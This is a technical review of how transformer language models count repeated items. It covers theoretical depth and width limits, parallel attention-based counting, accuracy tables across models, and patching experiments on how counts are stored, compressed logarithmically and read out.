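One method builds a histogram. Each word in the vocabulary gets its own direction in the vector, the attention head attends equally to every word in the input, and the output contains a separate tally for each vocabulary word. The vectors need at least as many entries as there are words to distinguish. Once the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the vector, some inputs cause an error that grows at least as fast as the square root of the input's length. A list drawn from nine fruits needs only nine distinguishable directions, so vector size shouldn't be an obstacle.

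The other method works with smaller vectors. The attention head attends only to tokens that match the one being counted, so c matching tokens each get a weight of 1/c, and an MLP block converts 1/c back into c. The weights for counts of 2 and 3 differ by 0.17, but those for 29 and 30 differ by only 0.001. To separate such close values, the MLP block must widen in proportion to the length of the input.

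Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit for transformers with any number of layers. It rests on inputs made of N copies of one token followed by the token to be counted. If two words have almost the same vector, then N copies of the right word look almost the same as N copies of the wrong one. The right answers differ by N, so at least one of the model's answers must be far off. For a model with l layers, vectors of size d and a vocabulary of v words, the worst error is at least

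N/2 − S^l × R / (v^(1/d) − 1)

where R bounds the length of the input vectors and S bounds how much one layer can amplify a difference between them. Layers appear in the formula only as the exponent of S. If S is above 1, extra layers do loosen the limit, but they do it by magnifying small differences and not by providing more counting steps.

The limit is also far too weak to explain failures on short lists. With vectors of 4,000 entries, a vocabulary of 150,000 and no amplification (S and R both 1), the second term is about 335. The formula then allows zero error for any list shorter than about 670 items.

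### Parallel counting in trained language models

Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's deployed models, and found a mechanism much like the one in the end-marker example. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model places line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains.

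Several attention heads use the last line break as a reference point. Near the start of a line, each of these heads attends only to the line break. Further along, its attention shifts to recent tokens, so the share left on the line break roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. Suppose a head attends only to the line break for the first 10 tokens, then shifts its attention away over the next 20. Tokens average about four characters, so the head contributes an estimate of 40 characters when all its attention is on the line break and 120 when none is. It then adjusts the estimate for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Different heads cover different parts of the line, and their outputs add up to the count.

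Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The lines tested are up to 150 characters wide, or nearly 40 tokens, so a running count that moved one token per layer would need nearly 40 layers. The model also uses the count to predict line breaks, since replacing it in a few early layers with the average activations for a different count changed those predictions.

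The count is approximate. Probes trained after the second layer are typically off by about five characters. Heads in that layer refine the first layer's estimate, so depth adds some precision. Fixed-width text is also common in training data, and a model may learn a better method for it than for lists of fruit. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

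Shaffy and colleagues provide evidence from a task closer to item counting. They gave Qwen3-4B sequences of 256 letters, with n copies of the letter to be counted randomly placed among copies of another letter. Length doesn't vary with n, which avoids a confound that affects most early-layer probes. They fitted linear probes to the last token at 37 depths, and in all three repetitions the best probe used the output of the first layer. Its rounded prediction was exactly right for 67% of test prompts over counts from 0 to 256, 77% of those with counts from 1 to 10, and 62% of those with counts from 91 to 100.

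A running count could have reached only 2 by that point, so the last token must have gathered information from a large part of the sequence at once. The probe doesn't show that Qwen3-4B uses this information in its answer.

Causal evidence about answers given immediately comes from a different task. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered short records through long passages and asked models how many there were. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, a group of heads at the answer position attends to most of the records at the same time. Disabling those heads changed the reported number by 55% of the true count in Qwen3-8B and 25% in Gemma, compared with 4% and 6% for random heads in the same layers.

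Although the models gather the records in parallel, they still aren't good at this task. Across twelve groups of models, median accuracy in short passages was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Shan and colleagues suggest that each record adds noise while the representations of neighbouring counts move closer together. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply as the count rises, even in a process that doesn't need more sequential steps for higher counts.

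### Accuracy on undivided lists

If models count one item per layer, models with more layers should count longer lists correctly. Hasani and colleagues tested this on comma-separated lists of one repeated noun and had the models answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by list length. Hasani and colleagues report the number of layers for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma3-27B, and the rest come from the models' published configurations.

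| Model | Layers | 11–20 items | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 38 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 95 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 30 | 86 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 80 | 49 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 34 | 91 | 45 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 0 |

The best behavioural evidence for a depth limit is how accuracy varies with the number of layers. With the two models trained for mathematics left out, accuracy on lists of 11 to 20 items rises with every increase in depth. Parameter count alone can't explain this, because Gemma3-4B does much better than Qwen2.5-7B with far fewer parameters. The models with 26 to 34 layers also fail almost completely beyond 30 items, which is about where a counter that used one layer per item would run out of layers. Gemma3-27B, the only much deeper model,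 still gets 40% right on those longer lists.

The argument that counting further requires more layers becomes weaker when one tries to specify how many layers each item takes. At one layer per item, Gemma3-27B could count to about 60, but it got none of the lists of 41 to 50 items right. At the slower pace extrapolated from Qwen2.5-7B, it would reach about 42, which is consistent with that result. But at that pace Llama3-8B would reach only about 20, and it is right on nearly half of the lists of 21 to 30 items. Different models could count at different speeds, but then the number of layers no longer predicts much about how far a model can count.

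The samples may also be small. All the figures for Gemma3-27B in the table are multiples of 10%, which suggests as few as ten lists in each range. Gemma3-27B scores 9 points higher than Gemma3-4B on lists of 11 to 20 items, 25 points higher on the next range and 36 points higher on the one after. It has nearly twice as many layers, but its vectors are also larger, so even a comparison within one model family doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

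Training can matter as much as depth. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, but the math model counts lists of 11 to 20 items correctly 95% of the time, compared with 38% for the other. It also gave the right total 75% of the time for lists of 41 to 50 items, without writing any steps, when vertical bars split the lists into parts. So 28 layers are enough to take nearly fifty items into account in a single pass, at least when the list is already divided.

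Yehudai and colleagues also attribute differences between models to training. Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5 Mini, which were trained on a lot of code, mathematics or synthetic logic data, made much smaller counting errors than Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma2-2B. But the two better models are also deeper, with 36 and 32 layers compared with 28 and 26, so this comparison can't separate the effects of training and depth either.

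### What the wrong answers look like

The answers of Qwen2.5-7B keep growing at least up to lists of 25 items, whereas a counter that had run out of layers would stay at one number. The average errors that Hasani and colleagues report are also evidence against such a limit. If Qwen2.5-7B stopped at 17, its average error on lists of 21 to 30 items would be 8.5, but it is 2.19. Llama3-8B is wrong on 20% of the lists of 11 to 20 items and has an average error of 0.20, so practically every wrong answer must miss by exactly one.

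Beyond 30 items, the errors no longer rule out a counter that has stopped increasing. A model that answered "35" for every list would have an average error of 2.5 for 31 to 40 items and 10.5 for 41 to 50. Qwen2.5-7B's average errors are 5.29 and 10.50, so it does no better than that fixed guess in either range.

Qwen2.5-7B's preference for common numbers probably contributes to its near misses, such as answering 15 for 16 items or 25 for 24. If the activations only narrow the total to a few neighbouring numbers, a preference for the common ones will decide the answer. A model trained on more mathematics might represent the count more precisely, have a weaker preference for common numbers, or both, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

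Some deep models also fail on lists much shorter than their number of layers. Ait Hou and colleagues collected 102 wrong answers for lists of 11, 13 or 15 common words from a model with more than 60 layers, and 112 from a 46-layer Gemma model. Neither model could have run out of layers at 15 items, even if each item took twice as many layers as in Qwen2.5-7B. In the models Venkatesh studied, linear probes could predict the right count even at the layers where the wrong answer formed. Those probes may have detected length instead of a count. Even so, a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the model had too few layers to count.

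### Counting limits in 2026 models

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* contains the largest set of measurements on recent models. It defines a model's counting capacity as the length up to which the model gives the exact number of identical items more often than not. The median over 205 models is 50 items, and the highest capacity is 627. Among the 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 reaches 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 96.

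These figures include both immediate answers and answers given after reasoning, so not all of them are single-pass results. However, in 77 models measured both ways, turning reasoning on left the capacity unchanged at the median. A typical single-pass limit of several dozen items therefore seems plausible.

Capacity also depends on how the list is written, even when the number of layers stays the same. One frontier model counts copies of the letter "a" up to 89 when they are separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they are separated by section signs. Among six open-weight models, the choice of symbol and separator accounts for 30% of the variation in capacity, compared with 39% for the choice of model.

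Above the limit, many wrong answers still rise with the true count and differ from it by a constant amount, often exactly 100. A running counter that had reached its limit couldn't produce these answers, because the model couldn't tell long lists of different lengths apart. Other wrong answers stay at the same round number over a range of lengths, as they would if the count had stopped.

Counting capacity increases with model size, with a correlation of 0.69 over the 103 models whose total parameter counts are public. But larger models usually have both more layers and larger vectors, and the theoretical results give reasons to expect either to help.

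Testing the effect of depth alone would require language models trained on the same data, with the same vector size but different numbers of layers. Yehudai and colleagues came closest with small transformers trained only to count, using sequences of 100 tokens and vectors of 64 entries. Adding layers and attention heads lowered the error and let the models handle larger vocabularies, but with a large enough vocabulary, every configuration performed close to random guessing.

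## How counts are arranged in activation space

A model with enough layers to count a long list may still get the number wrong if its activations for 29 and 30 items are almost the same. How similar they are depends on how the model arranges counts in activation space. At each token, Qwen2.5-7B has a vector of 3,584 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The points for counts of one to nine could lie on a straight line, either evenly spaced or with gaps that shrink as the count rises, or they could lie on a curve.

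### Moving an item from one count to another

Hasani and colleagues tried to change an item's count by adding a vector to its activations. At each layer, they averaged the activations at each item position i over lists of different fruits to get a mean, m(i). To make a third apple behave like a sixth, they added m(6) − m(3) to its activations in layers 21 to 26. If that apple ends a list of three, the model should then answer "6" instead of "3".

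They also computed the vectors from fruit lists and added them to items in lists of animals. The table gives the results by the size of the shift:

| | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, CI | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Fruit vectors on animal lists, CI | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Fruit vectors on animal lists, accuracy (%) | 54 | 58 | 78 | 81 |

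Every CI score is above the 0.5 that damage alone could produce. Accuracy, which presumably measures how often the model gave exactly the intended number, is easier to interpret. On animal lists, the average CI is 0.72 and average accuracy is 68%, so the shift fails about a third of the time. The size of the shift has no consistent effect, since a shift of four scores lowest in the original test and highest on animals.

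The edited layers overlap with layers 19 to 23, where the same model seems to read counts from a divided list. The edit therefore probably changes a finished count shortly before the model uses it, so we learn little from it about how the model computed that count. Hasani and colleagues report no results for other layers, so we don't know whether the same addition would work at layer 10.

### What the additions establish

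The activations at a particular third apple equal m(3) + d, where m(3) is the average for third items and d is this apple's difference from that average. Adding m(6) − m(3) gives m(6) + d, which replaces the third-item average with the sixth-item average and leaves d unchanged.

This works only if d means much the same at both positions. If the model had unrelated codes for "third apple" and "third dog", vectors from fruit lists would not shift the count in animal lists. So the experiment is good evidence that the model separates number from item identity, at least in these layers. Hasani and colleagues describe the count information as "at least partly disentangled", which fits an accuracy of 68%. The vectors may still mix the count with the item's place in the list, because both change between the third position and the sixth.

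Hasani and colleagues call this property linear additivity, but it doesn't require the counts to lie on a line. Each pair of positions has its own vector, and such vectors lead from one point to another in any arrangement. Here is an invented example with five counts on a curve in two dimensions:

| Count | Point | Step to the next count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
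| 3 | (6, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (6, 4) | (−1, 1) |
| 5 | (5, 5) | |

To turn a 3 into a 5, we add the difference between their positions, (5, 5) − (6, 2) = (−1, 3). If a third coordinate were 1 for apples and −1 for dogs, the addition would leave it unchanged, so the same vector would work for both. No single vector adds one to every count in this arrangement. For example, the step from 1 to 2 is (4, 0), and adding it to a 3 gives (10, 2), which is still closer to 3 than to any other count.

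A fixed "add one" vector requires the counts to be equally spaced along a straight line. If they were spaced logarithmically, the distance from 1 to 2 would be the same as the distance from 5 to 10, so the vector that turns a 1 into a 2 would turn a 5 into a 10. Researchers could test for such a vector by adding m(2) − m(1) to the activation at the seventh apple and checking whether the model answers "8", but Hasani and colleagues don't report this test.

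Edits along a single fitted direction have worked less well in other models. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, edits at the last token had almost no effect, and edits at the items moved the answer only partway, in three of the six models.

Hasani and colleagues' result prompted Shan and colleagues to run a similar test on their own record-counting task. A linear probe predicted each record's place in the sequence with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen3-8B and 0.83 in Gemma, but pushing the last record's activations along the probe's direction didn't reliably raise or lower the answer at any layer. The test used only ten prompts per model, all with three records. These models also attend to most of the records when they answer, so changing only the last one may have little effect.

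If counts lie on a curve, that would explain why vectors between pairs of positions work better than a single fitted direction, which can only approximate the curve. The character counts that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a clear example. They follow a twisting curve in about six dimensions, yet replacing one count's average activation with another's still works. The evidence for item counts is indirect because the tests with single directions used different models and tasks.

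### Larger counts lie closer together

In the layerwise PCA plots of Hasani and colleagues, the points for later positions are closer together than those for earlier ones. Neighbouring items also have higher cosine similarity towards the end of the list. Hasani and colleagues call the pattern "logarithmic-like", but nine positions are too few to distinguish a logarithm from other curves that flatten out.

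They compare it to a result on written numbers. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave models a number to repeat and recorded the activations just before the answer. The numbers came from groups around 100, 1,000 and so on, plus a group from 1 to 20. The researchers projected the activations onto the first PCA direction and measured how the distance between neighbouring groups changes as the numbers grow. They summarize this in an index β, by which each gap is multiplied to get the next:

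- With equal spacing β is 10, because the gap from 100 to 1,000 is a tenth of the gap from 1,000 to 10,000.
- With logarithmic spacing β is 1, because every multiplication by ten covers the same distance.
- Below 1, the compression is even stronger than logarithmic.

The index was 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B, 0.83 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1.05 in Mistral-7B and 1.33 in Llama-3.2-1B. All four values indicate spacing far closer to logarithmic than to equal.

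A linear probe can hide this compression. When AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced PCA with a method that looks for the direction that best predicts the number, the index rose in every model, for example from 0.83 to 2.62 in LLaMA-2-7B. Such a method can pick a direction along which the numbers happen to be more evenly spaced. The item-count probes' high R² is therefore weak evidence that the counts are evenly spaced.

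Some of the compression may come from the length of the numbers, since larger numbers often take more tokens. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random letter strings of the same lengths. In most models the strings were less well ordered than the numbers. In Pythia they were almost as well ordered, with a β of 0.53, so a compressed ordering can evidently arise even when the inputs don't represent quantities.

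### Weber's law and the size of stated numbers

Weber's law comes from the study of human perception. It states that the smallest difference a person can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size:

ΔS / S = k

where S is the quantity, ΔS the smallest noticeable difference, and k a constant called the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 10 from 12, but needs 120 to notice a difference from 100. Logarithmic spacing produces this law if the noise is the same everywhere, because 10 and 12 are then exactly as far apart as 100 and 120.

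*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tests whether language models follow Weber's law. Like the work of AlQuabeh and colleagues, the paper studies the size of written numbers, such as the "47" in a sentence, rather than counts of items. A list of five apples contains no written number, and nobody has shown that a model represents "five apples so far" in the same way as a written "5".

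Cacioli placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in short sentences and measured the distance between the activations for every pair. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, logarithmic spacing fitted better than equal spacing at all 16 upper layers. In Llama, the correlation with logarithmic distances was 0.93 to 0.96 where the pattern was strongest, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for equal spacing. Length in tokens can't explain this, because 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens in Llama.

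Llama's and Mistral's activations were equally logarithmic, but the two models behaved differently when asked which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when the quantities differed by 5% and 89% of the time when one was three times the other. That gives a Weber fraction of about 0.20, with a wide margin of error. Mistral's accuracy didn't track the ratio of the two quantities.

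Cacioli then used a linear probe to find the direction in activation space that best predicts the logarithm of a number, and measured how much pushing the activations along it during this comparison task changed the probability of the answer. At layer 5 of Llama, the effect was 4.07 times that of pushing in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern is clearest, it was only 1.22 times, so a clear pattern in a layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses it there.

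I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratios. Even at layer 5, the probability changed by only 0.028. For layer 23, the paper gives the change as 0.001 in one place and 0.011 in another, and only the larger figure fits the ratio of 1.22. In Mistral, the ratio differed little between layers, at 2.85 for layer 13 and 2.29 for layer 22. Cacioli points out that the probe had 4,096 dimensions to fit 26 numbers, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well.

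Changing the activations at a late layer may also fail because Llama has already compared the quantities by layer 23 and passed on the result. Or Llama may still be using the quantities, but representing them along a curve or in several directions at once.

The result therefore doesn't contradict the additivity experiment, in which edits to layers 21 to 26 did change the answer. Those edits used a separate vector for each pair of positions and changed counts that the model apparently had not yet read. Cacioli again found logarithmic distances in Qwen2.5-7B but did not intervene in that model, so there is no direct comparison.

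### Whether crowding explains errors on long lists

Models could miscount long lists because their activations for large counts lie too close together, even if they have enough layers to count the items. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that each token added to a long sequence changes the attention weights less than the one before, with the change shrinking towards zero. If a model counts in a single parallel step, its activations for a list and for one an item longer would therefore become more alike as the lists grow.

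Training data may also contribute. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that small ones are far more common than large ones. In theory, a system with limited capacity should represent common values more finely, which leads to roughly logarithmic spacing. Nobody has tested this by changing the numbers in a model's training data.

On lists of up to nine repeated fruits, crowding is visible in the plots but doesn't seem to cause mistakes. When CountScope reads the ninth apple, it gives 9 a probability of 0.84. If crowding caused the errors, most of the remaining probability should go to 8, but 8 gets only 0.02 while 1 gets 0.08. The target prompt would produce 1 by itself, so these errors look like failed transfers. In lists of different fruits, however, neighbouring numbers do get mixed up.

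Shan and colleagues have the most direct evidence for larger counts. In passages of about 10,000 tokens, neighbouring totals become harder to tell apart as the number of records grows, mainly because their average activations move closer together. The activations for individual passages also vary a lot around those averages. When the researchers assigned each record to the position in the sequence with the nearest average activation, they were right only 46% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 40% in Gemma, with ten positions to choose from.

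Crowding of the kind that Weber's law describes would make accuracy fall gradually, though. Suppose a model's internal count has a random error that is typically 2% of the total. This is 0.2 items in a list of ten and 2 items in a list of a hundred, and the model answers correctly when the error is below half an item:

| Items in the list | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 99 | 79 | 60 | 38 | 20 |

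*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found that accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a tenth of the model's counting capacity, or about five items for a model that can count to 50. Real models therefore fail much more abruptly than they would if length had to increase fivefold for accuracy to fall from about 80% to 20%.

A different version of the crowding account could produce a sharp drop in accuracy. A list of identical items gives nearly the same activations every time, so the error need not be random. If later layers can separate two counts only when their activations are more than a certain distance apart, a model would count correctly up to some length and then give the same answer for several neighbouring lengths. Some models do repeat a round number in this way.

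But crowding can't explain wrong answers that keep rising with the true count. Gemini-3.7-flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit. When asked for only the last digit, it answered correctly up to the end of the tested range, so it must have distinguished neighbouring lengths. However, this model reasons before it answers, so the missing 100 could come from an error in its written reasoning.

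The linear readouts in the same study are compatible with larger counts lying closer together. At the earliest layer tested, the predicted count still rose beyond each model's limit, but in five of the six models it rose only 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as it had below the limit, and in the sixth it hardly rose at all. At the last layer, it fell as the lists got longer. However, the researchers had fitted the readouts to shorter lists, so a curve that bends away from the fitted direction would also produce these results, even if the points did not move closer together.

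Depth may also improve accuracy by reducing crowding. If later layers stretch the small gaps between large counts, as the layerwise PCA suggests they may, a deeper model could tell larger counts apart without passing a running total from item to item. To separate this explanation from one in which each item requires a fixed number of layers, researchers would need to compare models of different depths and measure how far apart neighbouring counts are relative to the variation between lists of the same length. If errors began at the same relative distance in every model, crowding would be the better explanation.

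## How the answer is read from the stored counts

By the end of a list, every apple and every comma holds a count, and the model has to produce one answer from these counts. The simplest way would be to copy the count at the last apple, which in an ordinary list is the total. Hasani and colleagues tested this by swapping the activations of the last k items between two lists of different lengths. If the model copied the last item's count, its answer would always be the other list's total.

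### Exchanging the ends of two lists

Suppose the source has seven apples, the target has four, and k is 1. The target's apples then hold 1, 2, 3 and 7, and the model tends to answer 7, as copying predicts. Now let the source have four apples and the target seven, so that the target's apples hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 4. Copying predicts a 4, but Hasani and colleagues report that the answer tends towards 6. They conclude that the model looks through the whole list for the largest stored number and answers

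max(N_source, N_target − k)

With k = 2, a source of three and a target of eight, this gives max(3, 6) = 6. The table shows the average CI scores for text models:

| Prompt order and items exchanged | Source shorter than target | Source longer than target |
|---|---|---|
| Question-first, k = 1 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Question-first, k = 2 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Question-last, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Question-last, k = 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

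The best scores are the least informative because they come from longer sources. The last item of a longer source holds the largest number in the patched list and also the latest, so the two accounts predict the same answer. Usually only a shorter source can distinguish them, and no score for a shorter source exceeds 0.5, which damage alone can produce. These scores are therefore weak evidence for a search.

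But the scores probably understate the effect. The supplement lists Qwen2.5's question-first scores for three versions of the exchange. At k = 1, they are 0.60 for items with their commas, 0.60 for items alone and 0.00 for commas alone. At k = 2, they are 0.95, 0.54 and 0.45. The averages, 0.40 and 0.65, match those of the table's two columns, which suggests that the table combines all three versions. The comma-only version exchanges nothing at k = 1, so it must score zero there. Leaving it out would raise the two scores from 0.25 and 0.54 to about 0.38 and 0.81.

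The full exchange, of items and commas together, gives much stronger results in Qwen2.5, where the predicted answer gets a probability of 0.91 for k = 2 and 0.95 for k = 3. Lists in this experiment apparently have two to nine items. If every pair of different lengths occurred equally often, a model that copied the last item would match the formula in only 73% of pairs for k = 2 and 82% for k = 3, so Qwen2.5 is probably doing more than copying. Llama 3's probabilities of 0.66 and 0.80 are no higher than copying would produce.

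### Why one exchanged item is not enough

When a single item comes from a shorter list, Qwen2.5 seems to keep its old answer more often than it switches to the predicted one. Averaged over both directions, the predicted answer has a probability of 0.59 and the old answer 0.38. If there are equally many pairs in each direction, these averages and the corrected scores imply that when the source is shorter, the predicted answer has a probability of about 0.37 and the old answer about 0.62. In the example above, the model would answer 7 more often than 6.

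The last comma can explain this. Each comma stores a count that is one item ahead, so the last comma in a list of seven already holds a 7, and exchanging only the last apple leaves that 7 in place. If the model searched the commas as well as the apples, it would still find the 7 and give the old answer.

The same idea makes a prediction for k = 2. With a source of three and a target of eight, the exchange replaces the last two apples and the comma between them. The sixth apple still holds a 6, but the comma after it holds a 7. A search over apples alone gives 6, which matches the formula, while a search that includes commas gives 7. Across all pairs of lengths, the wider search would match the formula in at most 63% of cases for k = 2 and 73% for k = 3. Llama 3, which relies more on commas, comes close to these values with 66% and 80%. Qwen2.5 is far above them, so its answer can't simply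 be the largest number at any token. Either Qwen2.5 gives the very last comma more weight than earlier ones, or its old answer survives at k = 1 for another reason.

An attention head could find the largest number without comparing the numbers one by one. Suppose the match score between a head's query and an apple's key rises by 3 with each step up in the apple's count. This example is invented, and nobody has identified such a head. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so each count would get about 20 times the weight of the one below it, and the largest would get about 95% of the total. But if the model stores larger counts closer together, the scores for 8 and 9 might differ by only 0.5. The 9 would then get just 1.6 times the weight of the 8, and the head would return a mixture of counts.

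The search may also cover the start of the list. That would help explain why Qwen2.5's answer stayed the same about half the time when Hasani and colleagues copied a single item there in the continued-counting experiment. A cleaner test, run offline, would copy the ninth apple of a long list onto the second apple of a list of five and check whether the model outputs "9".

### Reading the count when the question comes last

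Low scores are almost inevitable with the question last, because the models start out much less confident. The table gives the average probabilities, and the row for "nothing" shows the models' behaviour without a patch:

| What is exchanged, question-last | Qwen2.5, predicted | Qwen2.5, old | Llama 3, predicted | Llama 3, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Last item | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
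| Last two items, no comma | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| The comma between them | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Last two items and their comma | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

A perfect patch in Qwen2.5 would raise the predicted answer to 0.43 and lower the old one to 0.05, for a CI of 0.38. The full exchange of two items scores 0.28, about three quarters of that. Llama 3 scores 0.32 out of a possible 0.37. So both models take a number from the end of the list, even when the question comes after the list.

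When the question comes last, the models read the count almost entirely from the comma. Exchanging the comma alone changes the answer as much as exchanging the comma and both apples, while exchanging only the two apples does very little. When the question came first, the apples carried more of the count than the comma in Qwen2.5, so the order of the prompt seems to change which tokens the model reads. Since the model uses the comma when the question comes last, the harm from zeroing the last item probably came from disrupting how the model reads the tokens around it.

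### Lists divided into parts

If a model answers with the largest stored count, it should fail predictably when the count restarts partway through the list. In their follow-up study, Hasani and colleagues divided lists with vertical bars, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple". The count restarts after every bar, much as it does for a new kind of fruit in mixed lists, so no token stores the total. For the open models, each part had six to nine items, a range in which they usually count well. The researchers prompted the model to count each part and add up the results. In one condition the model gave only the total, and in another it first wrote the count of each part.

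The table gives the percentage of right answers for lists of 11 to 20 and 31 to 40 items:

| List and answer | Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 | Qwen2.5-7B, 31–40 | Llama3-8B, 11–20 | Llama3-8B, 31–40 | Gemma3-27B, 11–20 | Gemma3-27B, 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, at once | 38 | 6 | 80 | 2 | 100 | 40 |
| Plain, with steps | 45 | 3 | 29 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Divided, at once | 20 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
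| Divided, with a count for each part | 95 | 38 | 84 | 38 | 100 | 55 |

Bars alone make the models worse on the shorter lists. Llama3-8B's accuracy drops from 80% to 8%, although the bars should, if anything, make the task easier. For lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6% of Llama3-8B's wrong answers equal the size of the largest part, as do 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Hasani and colleagues attribute this to the largest-number rule.

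Llama3-8B's errors on the shorter lists fit that reading. Its average error there is 6.62, and answering with the largest part would miss by about 7 or 8. On lists of 21 to 30 items, answering with the largest part would fall short by about 17, but the average error is only 5.75, so the model can be doing this at most about a third of the time. The 13% for Qwen2.5-7B is weak evidence, because most of its errors must come from something else and the study doesn't report how often other wrong answers would match the largest part by chance.

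The rule of answering with the largest part's count fails on longer lists. For divided lists of 41 to 50 items, that answer would be wrong by more than 30, but Qwen2.5-7B's average error when answering immediately is 6.35, compared with 10.50 on plain lists. Although the model is almost never exactly right, its answers must grow with the total, so it combines information from several parts in a single pass.

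### Writing down the count of each part

When bars divide a list of 11 to 20 items into parts and Qwen2.5-7B writes a count for each part, its accuracy is 95%, compared with 38% when it answers immediately about a plain list. Other ways of marking the parts also beat the 38%. In the same range, accuracy is 100% with labels ("part1: apple, apple") and 74% with slashes.

Writing out steps without dividing the list hardly helps Qwen2.5-7B and makes Llama3-8B count much worse. This may be because the items are identical. A model that writes "7" halfway through a row of apples can't match the number to a particular apple. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* uses this argument to explain why reasoning left the typical counting capacity unchanged, even though the median model used 224 times as many output tokens. Three models in that study could handle other long tasks, such as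 following a chain of pointers, at loads several times their counting capacity, because they could write down each intermediate value and use it to find their place again. Bars and part labels similarly help a model find its place in a list of apples.

Stronger models show the same pattern on longer lists, with parts of 15 to 25 items. On lists of 51 to 100 items, GPT-4o is right 18% to 70% of the time when it answers immediately on an undivided list, and 83% to 96% of the time when the list is divided and it writes down the count for each part. Gemini-2.5-Pro does nearly as well on divided lists without visible steps, but it normally reasons before it answers, so it may not have produced these answers in a single pass.

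The errors that remain come mainly from the part counts. Hasani and colleagues checked the written counts separately from the addition, which they scored on the counts that the model had actually written:

| Model | Total right (%) | Part counts right (%) | Addition right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 53 | 86 |
| Llama3-8B | 49 | 48 | 96 |
| Gemma3-27B | 71 | 76 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 89 | 100 |
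| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94 | 94 | 97 |

The figures for part counts probably give the share of lists in which every part was counted correctly, which would explain why they look low for parts of six to nine items. With about four parts per list, Qwen2.5-7B would need to count each part correctly only 85% of the time to reach 53%.

Accuracy falls by more than the increase in the number of parts would explain. A list of 11 to 20 items has about two parts, and the model's 95% accuracy on the total implies roughly 97% for each part. A list of 41 to 50 items has about six parts, and the model's 24% accuracy there implies only about 79% for each. The parts don't get longer, so the model must be counting some of them less reliably or having more trouble reading the right count. CountScope readings show a similar decline, with the count at the last item of a part less clear in later parts.

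### From the list to the written counts

To trace how Qwen2.5-7B gets a number from the list into its reply, Hasani and colleagues looked at which tokens it attends to while writing. If a list has parts of three, four and six items, the model's attention just before it writes "4" for the second part peaks on that part's last item and last comma, and earlier items get much less. CountScope finds the part's count in these same tokens. The peak occurs in layers 19 to 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layers 13 to 18 in a Llama model of similar size, and layers 21 to 23 in Gemma3-4B.

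Attention weights don't show what information a head moves or whether the model uses it. Two further tests changed the activations. In the first, Hasani and colleagues zeroed the activations of the last item and comma of a part, one layer at a time, to see which layer the written count depends on. They also zeroed these activations in every layer and then restored one layer's from the normal run, to see which layer is enough to bring the count back.

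The other test, attention knockout, stops one head in one layer from attending to chosen tokens, here the last item and comma of a part, and leaves every other head unchanged. If the right number becomes less likely, that head was passing on information the model needed from those tokens. Zeroing the last apple would instead remove it for all heads at once.

The strongest effects were in layer 22. Head 13 in that layer mattered most for writing the count of a part, and it also attended most strongly to the part's last tokens. Head 1 in that layer mattered most for the final sum. So the model uses partly different heads to retrieve a count from the list and to retrieve the written counts for adding.

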